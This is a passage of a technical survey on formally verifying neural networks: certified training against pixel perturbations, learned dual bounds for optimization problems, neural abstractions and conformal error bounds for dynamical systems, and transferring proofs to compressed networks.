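The verifier is much larger than the predictor. The predictor has two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 channels, then layers of 100 and 10 units. The paper doesn't give parameter totals, but they can be roughly estimated from these widths. On a 28-by-28 image, with padding at the edges, the convolutional layers have 12,544 and 6,272 outputs. The predictor then has about 0.6 million weights, nearly all of them between the second convolutional layer and the 100-unit layer. A direct verifier with one set of dual variables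 per layer has about 7.7 million weights, or 12 times as many.

Gradient descent adjusts the predictor's weights $w$ and the verifier's weights $\theta$ together to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[(1-\kappa)\,\ell\big(P(x;w),\,y\big) + \kappa \log\big(1 + \zeta(V(\mathbf{x},y;\theta);\,x,w)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, $P$ the predictor, $V$ the verifier, $\mathbf{x}$ the predictor's activations on the image $x$, and $\kappa$ the weight of the specification. Lowering $\zeta$ both tightens the verifier's bounds and makes the predictor easier to verify. As printed, the logarithm is undefined when $\zeta$ is −1 or lower, and a good certificate should have $\zeta$ in that range. The intended term is probably $\log(1+e^{\zeta})$, which is defined for every $\zeta$.

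For two of the three datasets, the best value of $\kappa$ was 1, which removes the classification loss. The predictor still learned to classify, because the specification requires the right label to have the highest score. The perturbation size started at zero and rose to its target during the first half of the training steps.

### Results on three image datasets

The experiments used MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers in street photographs) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object). The specification requires the predicted label to stay correct when each pixel changes by up to a fixed amount, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Dvijotham and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training, adversarial training (which adds attacked images to the training data) and an earlier verified training method by Kolter and Wong. The table converts the reported error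 rates to accuracies.

| Dataset, pixel change | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | ordinary | 99.2% | 47.1% | 0% |
| | adversarial | 99.4% | 95.3% | 0% |
| | Kolter and Wong | 98.2% | 95.9% | 94.2% |
| | predictor-verifier | 98.8% | 97.1% | 95.6% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | ordinary | 93.4% | 12.6% | 0% |
| | adversarial | 93.0% | 76.4% | 0% |
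| | Kolter and Wong | 79.6% | 66.3% | 59.3% |
| | predictor-verifier | 83.4% | 66.9% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | ordinary | 73.7% | 0.01% | 0% |
| | adversarial | 61.0% | 31.9% | 0% |
| | predictor-verifier | 48.6% | 32.7% | 26.7% |

Verified accuracy is the share of test images that the network provably labels correctly under every allowed change. The accuracy under the strongest possible attack lies between the last two columns. For adversarial training on SVHN, it could be anywhere from 0 to 76.4%, because the verifier could prove nothing about the network. A verified accuracy of zero therefore does not mean that an attack succeeds on every image.

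Training for verifiability lowered clean accuracy on all three datasets compared with ordinary training. The largest drop was 25 points, on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, the adversarially trained network also withstood the attack better than the verified one. Each proof covers only changes to one image, and a new image needs new dual variables. The proofs rule out violations around the tested images, but the percentage of future images with a proof is a statistical estimate.

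Training on MNIST took 20 minutes to reach the best result and 6 minutes to match Kolter and Wong's method, which had needed 5 hours on a slightly slower graphics processor. After allowing for the hardware, Dvijotham and colleagues estimated the speed-up at about 25 times. They gave no training times for the other two datasets.

The learned dual variables contributed less than these results might suggest. With $\kappa = 1$ throughout, replacing the constant verifier with the best learned one raised verified accuracy from 95.0% to 95.6% on MNIST, from 54.1% to 58.5% on SVHN and from 27.8% to 29.2% on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, the 62.4% in the table came from a full verification run on what appears to be the same network, judging by its identical clean and attacked accuracy. The predicted dual variables alone therefore fell about 4 points short of what a longer search could prove.

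### Intervals overtook the learned verifier

Much of the same team soon dropped the second network and trained classifiers with interval bounds alone (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018, *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*). Their method is nearly the same as the constant verifier, but it uses a different loss, introduces the specification more slowly and treats the last layer slightly more tightly. Computing the bounds takes about as much computation as running the network twice, which allowed larger networks and more tuning.

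On MNIST with pixel changes of 0.1, interval training raised the best verified accuracy from 96.3% to 97.8%. With changes of 0.3, it rose from 80.7% to 92.0%. On CIFAR-10 with changes of 8/255 (about 0.03), it rose from 21.8% to 32.0%. These figures are not directly comparable with those from predictor-verifier training. The largest network had 17 million parameters, and Gowal and colleagues verified the results with an exact solver limited to ten minutes per image. They concluded that tighter relaxations, including their own learned dual variables, were not necessary.

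Intervals are loose on ordinary networks, but training changes the network until they become tight. This had limited success on ImageNet, a much harder dataset with 1,000 labels. With images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and changes of only 1/255, verified accuracy was 6.1%, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

CROWN-IBP, a later method by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, brought back a tighter relaxation for the final bound, which it computes with linear bound propagation. It still uses intervals for the ranges inside the network, and during training it gradually shifts from the tighter final bound to the interval bound. It reached a verified accuracy of 93.0% on MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.3 and 33.1% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

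In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues studied why tighter relaxations often train worse networks. They trained the same MNIST architecture with several relaxations and measured the share of images certified at a perturbation size of 0.3. To measure tightness, they applied each relaxation to one ordinarily trained network and added up the shares of images certified over a range of perturbation sizes.

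| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (intervals only at unstable neurons) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP, without the shift to intervals | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ (parallel lines above and below) | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The 3-point drop must come from gradient descent ending at worse weights, not from a limit of the relaxations. hBox is provably tighter than intervals, so on any given network it certifies every image that intervals certify. With a perfect optimizer, training with hBox would therefore do at least as well as training with intervals.

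Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to two properties of the training loss, discontinuity and sensitivity. The loss is discontinuous because CROWN's lower line for an unstable ReLU is $y \ge 0$ when the input range extends at least as far below zero as above it, and $y \ge x$ otherwise. Suppose a small change to the weights moves the range from [−1, 0.99] to [−1, 1.01]. The lowest output that the line allows then jumps from 0 to −1, and the gradient before the jump does not reflect it. Sensitivity means that the bound depends on the weights in a strongly nonlinear way even where it is continuous. Attempts to improve one property often made another worse.

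The bound $\zeta$ in predictor-verifier training has no such jumps, because the ranges and the predicted dual variables change continuously with the weights. So discontinuity doesn't explain why intervals outperformed this method. Likelier reasons are the extra computation the second network needs and the better training schedule used with intervals, since Gowal and colleagues attribute their results mainly to the speed and careful tuning that intervals allowed.

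All these methods change the program to make it provable, so they don't help with a finished program that can't be changed.

### Searching instead of predicting

Verifiers for trained networks still use the free parameters, but several recent ones search for good values from scratch for each query, as α,β-CROWN does with its slopes. *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (2024) searches this way for the straight lines that enclose each sigmoid. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) optimizes all the neurons' parameters together, because the best line for each neuron alone may not give the best bound on the output.

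Searching for dual variables makes sense for a single hard query, since the computer can keep improving the bound until the proof succeeds. Predicting them saves time when there are thousands of similar problems to solve one after another, as in training and in industrial optimization, where research on predicted dual variables has continued.

### Restoring feasibility

Dual variables for the layer equations can take any value because the equations hold exactly in every real run. Multipliers for inequalities have to satisfy constraints. For example, *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) requires one group of multipliers to be nonnegative. A neural network that predicts multipliers can satisfy a sign constraint if every negative output is replaced by zero, although Dvijotham and colleagues thought in 2018 that such constraints would rule out using a network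 because its outputs are only approximate.

Equality constraints on the dual variables need more work. A linear program with bounded variables has the form

$$\min_x \; c^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ax \ge b, \quad l \le x \le u$$

Since this is a minimization, its dual gives a lower bound on the cost:

$$b^\top y + l^\top z^l - u^\top z^u, \qquad A^\top y + z^l - z^u = c, \qquad y,\, z^l,\, z^u \ge 0$$

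A network that predicted all three vectors would almost never satisfy the equation exactly. Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2024), in *Dual Lagrangian Learning for Conic Optimization*, let it predict only $y$ and calculate the rest:

1. Replace the negative entries of $y$ by zero.
2. Compute the remainder $r = c - A^\top y$.
3. Set $z^l = \max(0, r)$ and $z^u = \max(0, -r)$.

The equation now holds because $z^l - z^u = r$. These values also give the best bound for the given $y$. Increasing an entry of both $z^l$ and $z^u$ by the same amount would preserve the equation but lower the bound, since $l$ is less than $u$.

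Suppose two power stations have to supply at least 4 units of electricity. Each can produce up to 3 units, the first at a cost of 2 per unit and the second at 3. The cheapest plan uses 3 units from the first and 1 from the second, and costs 9. If the network predicts $y = 2.5$, the remainders are −0.5 and 0.5, and the bound is $4 \times 2.5 - 3 \times 0.5 = 8.5$. This proves that no plan costs less than 8.5. A poor prediction of $y = 5$ gives remainders of −3 and −2 and a valid but loose bound of $20 - 9 - 6 = 5$. Without the second and third steps, the same prediction would give a false bound of 20.

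The third step serves the same purpose as the maximization inside $\zeta(\lambda)$. In both cases, known ranges for the variables allow a simple formula to compensate for the network's errors. If the variables have no known ranges, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck suggest adding large artificial ones. These must contain an optimal solution; otherwise, the result may bound the optimal value of a different problem.

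The method also covers other convex problems, where the predicted variables may have to lie in a cone, which generalizes a sign constraint. The method then moves the network's output along a fixed direction until it reaches the cone. A formula gives the remaining variables for some of these problems, but for others the computer has to solve a smaller optimization problem to find them. *Optimization Learning* (2025) describes the general design as a learned model followed by a completion layer.

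On nine sets of linear problems, the average gap between the bound and the true optimum ranged from 0.07% to 1.93%, and the largest gap was 3.31%. DC3, a general method for neural networks with constraints, had average gaps of 20% to 275%. On nonlinear production-planning problems, the new method's average gap was at most 1.03%, but its largest was 21.68%. Even that bound was valid, so the bad prediction only made it looser.

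### Certified answers and a fallback

*Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) uses such bounds to decide when to trust a network. The task is to find the cheapest way for power stations to meet demand. One network outputs a plan, and a repair step makes it feasible. A second network predicts dual variables, which the completion step turns into a lower bound on the cost of any plan. If the plan costs 101 and the bound is 100, the plan is at most 1% more expensive than the best one, even if the best one is unknown. If the gap exceeds a limit chosen by the user, a classical solver handles the query instead.

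The test used 240,000 queries per grid. The largest grid had 1,445 generators and 16,049 lines, and the two networks together had 7.4 million parameters. With a 1% limit, the combined system was 925 times as fast as a classical solver running on a simulated set of 24 processors. The speedup excludes the 70 minutes of training. The classical solver needed about 12 minutes for the whole batch, so the combined system saves time overall only after about six such batches.

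Falling back to the solver preserves the guarantee but can remove most of the speedup. On the smallest grid, one pair of networks trained for a 1% limit was 1,783 times as fast as the solver at that limit. At a 0.5% limit, the same pair was only 1.9 times as fast, because far more queries went back to the solver.

*Tightening optimality gap with confidence through conformal prediction* (2025) presents a method for narrowing the gap without a fallback. The method starts with feasible predictions, which give a valid bound on each side of the optimum, then uses the errors on a calibration set to tighten the bounds. The tighter bounds hold with a chosen probability, so the true optimum can fall outside them.

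## Neural surrogates of a dynamical system, with proven or sampled error

The proofs so far concern what a program outputs at one moment. Safety over time, such as avoiding a collision, also depends on the dynamics, the rule that maps the whole system's current state to its next state. This rule includes the controller, and we write it as $x_{k+1} = f(x_k)$, where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$.

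$f$ is often hard to verify because it contains square roots, exponentials or sines. One solution is to train a neural network $N$ to approximate $f$, prove a bound on the difference between them, and verify the network instead. *Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) introduced this method. Its networks had 10 to 28 neurons and were larger than the short formulas they replaced, but they were easier to analyse because they were piecewise linear.

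### Why safety transfers and failure does not

A network $N$ is a neural abstraction of $f$ with error bound $\varepsilon$ over a region $X$ if

$$|f(x) - N(x)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

The verifier then analyses the network together with a disturbance that can take any value up to $\varepsilon$ at each step:

$$x_{k+1} = N(x_k) + d_k, \qquad |d_k| \le \varepsilon$$

Safety transfers because every real run that stays in $X$ is also a run of the disturbed network. For such a run $x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots$, let $d_k = f(x_k) - N(x_k)$. Then $x_{k+1} = f(x_k) = N(x_k) + d_k$, and the error bound gives $|d_k| \le \varepsilon$. So if no run of the disturbed network reaches an unsafe state, no real run does either. Abate and colleagues prove the same result in continuous time, where $f$ gives the rate of change instead of the next state.

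Suppose $N(x) = 0.5x$, $x_0$ is between −1 and 1, and every state with $|x| > 1.3$ is unsafe. Suppose also that the error bound $\varepsilon$ holds for all $x$ from −2 to 2. If $|x_k|$ is at most $b_k$, then $|x_{k+1}|$ is at most $b_{k+1} = 0.5\,b_k + \varepsilon$.

| Error bound $\varepsilon$ | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
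| 0.7 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.35 | 1.4 |

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one step takes every state between −1 and 1 to a state between −0.6 and 0.6, so the system can never leave the starting interval and is safe forever. With $\varepsilon = 0.7$, the bound passes 1.3 at step three and the proof fails.

The failure does not show that the real system is unsafe. Both $f(x) = 0.5x$ and $f(x) = 0.5x + 0.7$ are within 0.7 of $N$ everywhere. The first system never goes beyond 1. The second, started at 1, moves to 1.2, 1.3 and 1.35, which is a real violation. The disturbed network is the same in both cases, so analysing it cannot distinguish them. The verifier has to include the disturbance because without it, the state of $N$ shrinks from 1 towards 0 and appears safe, even when the real system is the second one.

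How small $\varepsilon$ has to be depends on the dynamics. If one step of $N$ multiplies the distance between two states by at most $L$, the gap between a run of $N$ and the matching real run after $k$ steps is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1})$$

For $L = 0.5$, the gap never exceeds $2\varepsilon$. For $L = 1.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound reaches 11.3 after ten steps, so a small one-step error bound may be useless over a long run.

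The argument covers only runs that stay inside the region $X$. If the error bound above held only from −1.1 to 1.1, the argument would fail for $\varepsilon = 0.7$, because the state could reach 1.2 after one step. The difference between $f$ and $N$ could be anything there. A complete safety proof therefore has to show that the disturbed network stays inside $X$ and avoids the unsafe states.

### Building and analysing an abstraction

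Abate and colleagues build the network in a loop. Gradient descent first fits $N$ to $f$ at a set of sampled states. The SMT solver dReal, which can handle exponentials and sines, then searches all of $X$ for a state where $N$ and $f$ differ by more than the target error. If it finds one, the loop adds that state and some neighbours to the training samples and trains again. If dReal proves no such state exists, the loop ends. As with learned dual variables, bad training can make the proof fail but never produces a false one.

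A ReLU network is linear wherever no neuron switches on or off. The second stage uses this property to divide $X$ into pieces with linear dynamics. SpaceEx, a tool for such systems, then computes a set that contains every state the disturbed network can reach within a time limit. Its speed depends heavily on the number of pieces. The 26 neurons of one network have about 67 million on-off combinations, but a tree search that abandons impossible combinations early found only 8 that occur in $X$.

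The alternative is to analyse $f$ directly. Abate and colleagues compared their method with Flow\*, an established tool that approximates $f$ by high-order polynomials.

| System | Flow\* on $f$ itself | Neural abstraction, total | Part spent proving the error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 1.3 s | 215 s | 194 s |
| Steam governor | 62 s | 219 s | 177 s |
| Exponential | failed after 1,034 s | 308 s | 278 s |
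| Water tank | no result | 49 s | 0.001 s |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | no result | 19 s | 0.5 s |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | no result | 59 s | 15 s |

Direct analysis was much faster on the first two systems. The last three contain roots, whose slopes grow without limit near zero. Flow\* needs derivatives, so it cannot handle these systems, while the abstraction only has to match the values of $f$.

Each of the six proofs covers only 1 to 2 time units. This limit matters for the water tank, whose level $x$ changes at the rate $1.5 - \sqrt{x}$. The proof shows that a nearly empty tank stays below a level of 2 for 2 time units, but solving the equation shows that the level passes 2 after about 5.8 time units and keeps rising towards 2.25, where the rate is zero.

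An older way to divide a region into linear pieces is to lay a regular mesh over it and interpolate between the corners. For the jet engine, a mesh with 8 pieces had an error bound of 1.33, while networks with an average of 9 pieces had an average bound of 0.11. Part of this advantage may come from computing the mesh's bound with a general formula based on second derivatives, which may be pessimistic, while dReal checks the network's actual error.

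### Proving the error bound faster

For the three slowest systems in the table, most of the time went into proving the error bound. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, speed up this stage by replacing $f$ with straight-line bounds, so that an ordinary neural network verifier can do the work. Their method covers $X$ with boxes. In a box with centre $c$, Taylor's theorem gives

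$$f(x) = f(c) + f'(c)\,(x - c) + r, \qquad R^{\min} \le r \le R^{\max}$$

with a matching formula for several variables. The remainder $r$ is the error of the tangent, and its range shrinks to about a quarter when the box shrinks to half its width. For each box, the method then does the following:

1. If $R^{\max} - R^{\min}$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, split the box in two.
2. Otherwise, use the verifier Marabou to search for a state where $N$ differs by $\varepsilon$ or more from the tangent plus $R^{\max}$ or the tangent plus $R^{\min}$, in the direction that could hide a real error.
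3. If there is no such state, certify the box.
4. If Marabou returns a state, compute the true error there. If it exceeds $\varepsilon$, the state is a real counterexample. If not, split the box and continue.

Suppose $f(x) = x^2$ for $x$ from 0 to 1, the network's output is always 0.05 too low, and the error bound is $\varepsilon = 0.1$. In a box with centre $c$ and half-width $h$, the remainder is $(x-c)^2$, which is at most $h^2$. For the whole range, $h = 0.5$ and the remainder can reach 0.25, which exceeds $\varepsilon$, so the method splits the range without running Marabou. In each half, the remainder is at most 0.0625. Marabou finds a possible error of 0.1125 at the centre, but the true error there is only 0.05, so the method splits again. In each quarter, the remainder is at most about 0.016 and the possible error is at most 0.066, which is below $\varepsilon$, so the bound holds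 over the whole range.

The method treats each output of $f$ separately, so it can use a few large boxes for an output that is nearly linear and many small ones for an output that curves sharply. The comparison with dReal used small networks and networks with three layers of 64 neurons. These are the times for the larger ones:

| System | Error bound proved | Local tangents and Marabou | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
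| Water tank | 0.007 | 0.56 s | 458.91 s |
| Nonlinear oscillator | 0.165 | 0.35 s | 234.52 s |
| Jet engine | 0.012 | 19.27 s | over 1 hour |
| Steam governor | 0.06 | 69.47 s | over 1 hour |
| Exponential | 0.04 | 3.92 s | over 1 hour |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 0.25 | 48.76 s | over 1 hour |
| Low-thrust spacecraft | not given | 94.51 s | over 1 hour |

The method was about 820 times as fast on the water tank, and parallel processing on a desktop computer can explain only a small part of the speedup. The spacecraft has seven variables, five for its state and two for its thrust. But Mathiesen and colleagues give no $\varepsilon$ for it, so it is hard to tell how difficult that proof was. Any network that approximates a bounded function has some error bound, and a looser bound is easier to prove.

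An error bound also has to cover the states used in the proof. The new water-tank bound holds for levels from 0.1 to 10, but the earlier safety proof started with levels from 0 to 0.01. The new bound therefore cannot be used in that proof, although it is much tighter than the 0.097 bound proved for the small network.

The experiments prove the error bound but do not compute reachable states. A network with 192 neurons may divide the region into many more pieces than one with 12, so some of the time saved in proving the bound could be lost in computing reachable states. Mathiesen and colleagues also apply the method when $f$ is itself a large network and $N$ is its compressed copy.

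### Counterexamples behind a low average error

Another test concerns a network that takes a starting state with two variables and returns the next 50 states at once, 0.02 time units apart. The network follows an idea from Koopman theory, in which a nonlinear system becomes linear after a suitable change of coordinates. One part converts the state into new coordinates, a matrix advances it step by step, and another part converts each result back.

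After training on 10,500 runs, the network had a mean squared error of 0.002 on validation data. Mathiesen and colleagues then tried to prove that every predicted value is within 0.1 of the true one. In 163 seconds, the method certified 99.03% of the starting region and found 29 counterexamples. Each counterexample pairs a starting state with one wrong output, and all 29 come from two starting states near a corner of the region. Mathiesen and colleagues suggest that training data often cover corners poorly.

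The low average error is consistent with the counterexamples. Because 0.1 squared is 0.01, a mean squared error of 0.002 could still occur with up to a fifth of the predictions wrong by 0.1.

For a starting state in the certified part of the region, all 50 predictions are within 0.1 of the true states. The bound covers all 50 steps, so errors can't build up past that. If the predicted states also stay more than 0.1 away from every unsafe state, the real system is safe at those 50 moments, though the bound doesn't cover the times between them. In the remaining 0.97% of the region, the predictions may or may not be within 0.1, so a designer could exclude that part or split it further.

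### Precision against cost

A tighter error bound usually requires a more complicated network, which is harder to analyse. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate, 2023) compares piecewise constant networks, piecewise linear networks, and smooth networks with sigmoid units. The table gives averages over ten runs, with the error bounds summed over the variables.

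| System | Kind of network | Error bound | Total time | Part spent on reachable states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | constant | 1.97 | 33 s | 16 s |
| | linear | 0.12 | 86 s | 4 s |
| | smooth | 0.08 | 368 s | 266 s |
| Water tank, 4 variables | constant | 2.57 | 232 s | 16 s |
| | linear | 0.80 | 21 s | 0.1 s |
| | smooth | 0.35 | 133 s | 30 s |
| Neural ODE | constant | 1.83 | 70 s | 1.6 s |
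| | linear | 0.20 | 18 s | 0.04 s |
| | smooth | 0.20 | 127 s | 77 s |

The smooth networks were the most precise but took the longest to analyse. On these three systems, the piecewise constant networks took longer to analyse than the piecewise linear ones, although they should have been the fastest. Edwards and colleagues attribute this to the large errors of the piecewise constant networks. A large disturbance spreads the reachable states over more of the region, so the tool has more to compute.

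The bound of 1.97 is also poor because it is only about a fifth lower than the bound from a constant approximation. In that system, one variable changes at a rate between −1 and 2 and the other at a rate between 0 and 2, so replacing the rates with their middle values, 0.5 and 1, gives an error bound of $1.5 + 1 = 2.5$. The surrogates that achieved 1.97 used 73 pieces on average. However, 1.97 is a bound for the worst piece. Edwards and colleagues also compute a separate bound for each piece, which is often much lower, and they keep the overall bound wherever the solver can't confirm a lower one.

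Scaling to more variables is still a problem. For a water tank model with six variables, proving the error bound took 323 seconds on average and 1,619 seconds in the slowest successful run. Three other attempts did not finish within half an hour.

The neural ODE in the table is a system whose dynamics are a neural network with three hidden layers. Its piecewise linear surrogate is a smaller network, with only 5 neurons. Flow\* took 205 seconds to analyse the original, while the surrogate took 18 seconds, including training and proof. However, the surrogate's analysis has to allow for a disturbance of 0.2, which may be too much for a demanding specification.

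### An error bound from samples

All these proofs require a formula for $f$, or at least reliable bounds on it. Engineers often have only a simulator or recorded data. They can still train a surrogate and measure its errors on new runs, but other runs may produce larger errors than any they measured. Conformal inference uses these measurements to compute an error bound that holds with a chosen probability.

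Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, apply it to simulators; a conference version followed in 2022. They draw starting conditions at random, simulate each run, and compute how well it satisfies the specification. A surrogate learns to predict this number from the starting conditions. Half of the runs serve as training data. The other half provide $n$ residuals, which are the absolute differences between the predicted and the true values. The error margin $d$ is the $k$-th smallest residual, where

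$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

If $n = 999$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, then $k = 1000 \times 0.99 = 990$. The prediction for a new run is then within $d$ of the true value with probability at least 99%.

The rule assumes only that the 999 residuals and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this, whatever the surrogate or the shape of the distribution. Apart from ties, the new residual is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 99% probability of being among the 990 smallest. A bad surrogate has large residuals, which make $d$ large but don't change this probability.

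The margin $d$ can replace a proven $\varepsilon$ in the bound $U + \varepsilon$, where $U$ is the largest violation the surrogate predicts. If $U + d$ is zero or less, a new run meets the specification with at least 99% probability. A proven bound would exclude every violation, but here up to 1% of runs may violate the specification, with no proven limit on the size of the violation. At a violation rate of 1%, the chance of at least one violation in 100 independent runs is 63%.

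The violations may also be concentrated in one place. Fan and colleagues note that the guarantee is an average over all starting conditions and does not hold for each one. For the Koopman network, if the starting states are spread evenly over the region, at least 99.03% of them have errors of at most 0.1, so an exact 99% margin would be no larger than 0.1. That margin would be correct but would not reveal the two bad starting states near the corner.

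### Safe, unsafe and unknown regions

Fan and colleagues use the margin to label boxes of starting conditions. For each box, they take the lowest and highest predictions and widen this range by $d$. They label the box safe if the whole range meets the specification and unsafe if the whole range violates it. Otherwise, they split the box and simulate new runs in each part. They tried several kinds of surrogate, including neural networks, but the reported results use Gaussian processes, a statistical regression method, because these gave the smallest residuals.

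One case study was an underpowered car that has to swing back and forth to climb a hill. With 100 simulations per box and $\alpha = 0.05$, the method divided the starting positions and speeds into 364 boxes and labelled 88.7% of the area safe and 11.3% unsafe. In the experiments, the method also labelled a box unsafe if it reached the minimum size and contained one failing run. Such a box therefore contains a real counterexample, but a box labelled safe can still contain some failures.

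Two details weaken the stated 95%, and the first is the number of runs. The studies of a blood-glucose simulator used only 10 simulations per box, so an even split leaves 5 residuals. The rule then requires the sixth smallest of these five residuals, which does not exist. Even the largest supports a probability of only $5/6$, or 83%, and 95% requires at least 19 residuals. *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators* (2026) avoids this problem by adding an infinite value to the list of residuals, so that too few runs give an infinite margin instead of a false guarantee.

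The method also splits boxes until their ranges look good. The rule allows at most a 5% chance that a box is labeled "safe" and a new run from it then fails. If a bad box is labeled "safe" in only one of ten random repetitions, up to half of the new runs in those cases could fail without exceeding the limit. Fan and colleagues derive the probability for all safe boxes together from the probability for a single box, without correcting for this selection.

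### What the newer methods add

An error margin for each step gives only a weak guarantee over a long run. If each of 50 steps has a 99% chance of staying within its margin, the chance that all of them do is only guaranteed to be at least 50%. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) therefore gives each calibration run a single score that covers all its steps. The resulting sets contain an entire new run with the chosen probability.

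That paper also accounts for luck in the calibration data. The 99% in the basic rule is an average over all possible calibration sets. With 999 residuals, the true probability varies from set to set around 99%, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. The newer guarantee adds a chosen level of confidence that the calibration data are good enough for the stated probability to hold for future runs.

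*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) combines sampled margins with formal verification. A learned network predicts how the system moves under a given controller, and conformal margins allow for the network's errors. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN can then check whether the predicted states, widened by the margins, avoid the unsafe states. The check of the network can be exact, but the conclusion about the real system is probabilistic because the margins cover the errors only with a certain probability.

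Exchangeability is the hardest assumption to maintain in use. The calibration runs depend on the starting states and the controller. If a designer retrains the controller or an adversary chooses the starting state, the new runs come from a different distribution and the old margin is no longer guaranteed. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) uses a robust form of conformal inference, which widens the margin to allow for a limited difference between calibration and use, though someone still has to justify that limit.

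### How many samples would find every unsafe region

More samples allow a smaller $\alpha$, which raises the question of whether enough samples could replace a proof. In *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) study how many samples are needed to estimate the full set of reachable states. A probabilistic guarantee can hold even when the estimate misses a small region far from the rest, because few runs end there. They instead require every reachable state to be within a distance $r$ of the estimate, and every point in the estimate to be within $r$ of a reachable state.

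This is possible under some conditions. The set of starting states must have no thin spikes, every part of it must have a minimum chance of being sampled, and the dynamics must be Lipschitz with a known constant $L$. But Liu and colleagues prove that for some systems of this kind, any estimate based on fewer than

$$\frac{1}{2^{n+1}} \left(\frac{e^{LT} R}{r}\right)^{n} \ln \frac{1}{2\delta}$$

independent runs misses the target with a probability above $\delta$. Here $n$ is the number of state variables, $T$ the length of the run, and $R$ the size of the set of starting states, measured as the radius of a ball with the same volume.

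For $LT = 1$, a precision of a tenth of $R$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the formula gives about 360 runs with two variables and 12 million with six. The conformal rule can give a 99% guarantee with as few as 99 residuals for either number of variables, because the estimate may miss 1% of the runs, wherever they end. The lower bound assumes independent samples. In experiments with a simulated robot arm, Liu and colleagues also chose starting states adversarially to find extreme outcomes. This reduced the error for a given number of runs, but the error still grew with the number of variables.

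## Carrying a guarantee from a large network to its compressed copy

Engineers compress neural networks to run them on devices with little memory or power. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, pruning sets unimportant weights to zero, and distillation trains a smaller network to imitate a larger one's outputs. A proof about the original network does not automatically hold for a copy with different weights, even if the two are about equally accurate on held-out data. The guarantee carries over if the copy's outputs are provably close to the original's and the original meets the specification by a large enough margin.

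### How much of the margin survives

Let $f$ be the large network and $g$ its copy, each with one score per label. Suppose that for every input $x$ in a region $X$, the large network scores the right label $y$ at least $m$ above every other label $i$. Suppose also that each of the copy's scores is within $\varepsilon$ of the original's:

$$f_y(x) - f_i(x) \ge m, \qquad |g_j(x) - f_j(x)| \le \varepsilon \;\text{ for every label } j$$

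The number $m$ is the margin. At worst, compression lowers the right label's score by $\varepsilon$ and raises a wrong label's score by $\varepsilon$, so

$$g_y(x) - g_i(x) \;\ge\; \big(f_y(x) - \varepsilon\big) - \big(f_i(x) + \varepsilon\big) \;\ge\; m - 2\varepsilon$$

If $m - 2\varepsilon$ is positive, the copy gives the right label everywhere in $X$. With $\varepsilon = 0.6$, a margin of 1.5 in the large network guarantees the copy a margin of at least 0.3, which proves the property. If the large network's margin is 1.0, the lower bound on the copy's margin is −0.2, so the copy may or may not be right. For example, suppose the large network's scores are 1.0 for the right label and 0 for the wrong one. A copy with scores of 0.4 and 0.6 picks the wrong label, and a copy with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 picks the right one, though both are within 0.6 of the original.

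For a specification that limits a single output, compression reduces the margin by at most $\varepsilon$, because only one score matters. Even for labels, $2\varepsilon$ may be too pessimistic. If compression raises both scores by 0.6, the margin does not change. A verifier can tighten the bound by adding a last layer to both networks that subtracts one score from the other, then bounding the change in that difference. If the difference changes by at most 0.7, a margin of 1.0 in the large network leaves at least 0.3 in the compressed one.

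The same inequality also applies to errors. If the large network scores a wrong label 1.5 above the right one on some input, a copy with $\varepsilon = 0.6$ scores that label at least 0.3 above the right one, so the copy also misclassifies that input.

### Tracking the difference neuron by neuron

This requires a proven $\varepsilon$. In *ReluDiff*, Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) pair each neuron of the original network with the corresponding neuron of the copy and bound the difference between the two, layer by layer. They call this differential verification. It takes into account that both networks receive the same input, unlike the more obvious method of computing a range for each network's output and subtracting the ranges.

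Two rules do most of the work. Suppose a neuron has the value $a$ in the original and $a'$ in the copy, and the next layer multiplies it by $w$ in the original and $w'$ in the copy. Then

$$w'a' - wa = w'(a' - a) + (w' - w)\,a$$

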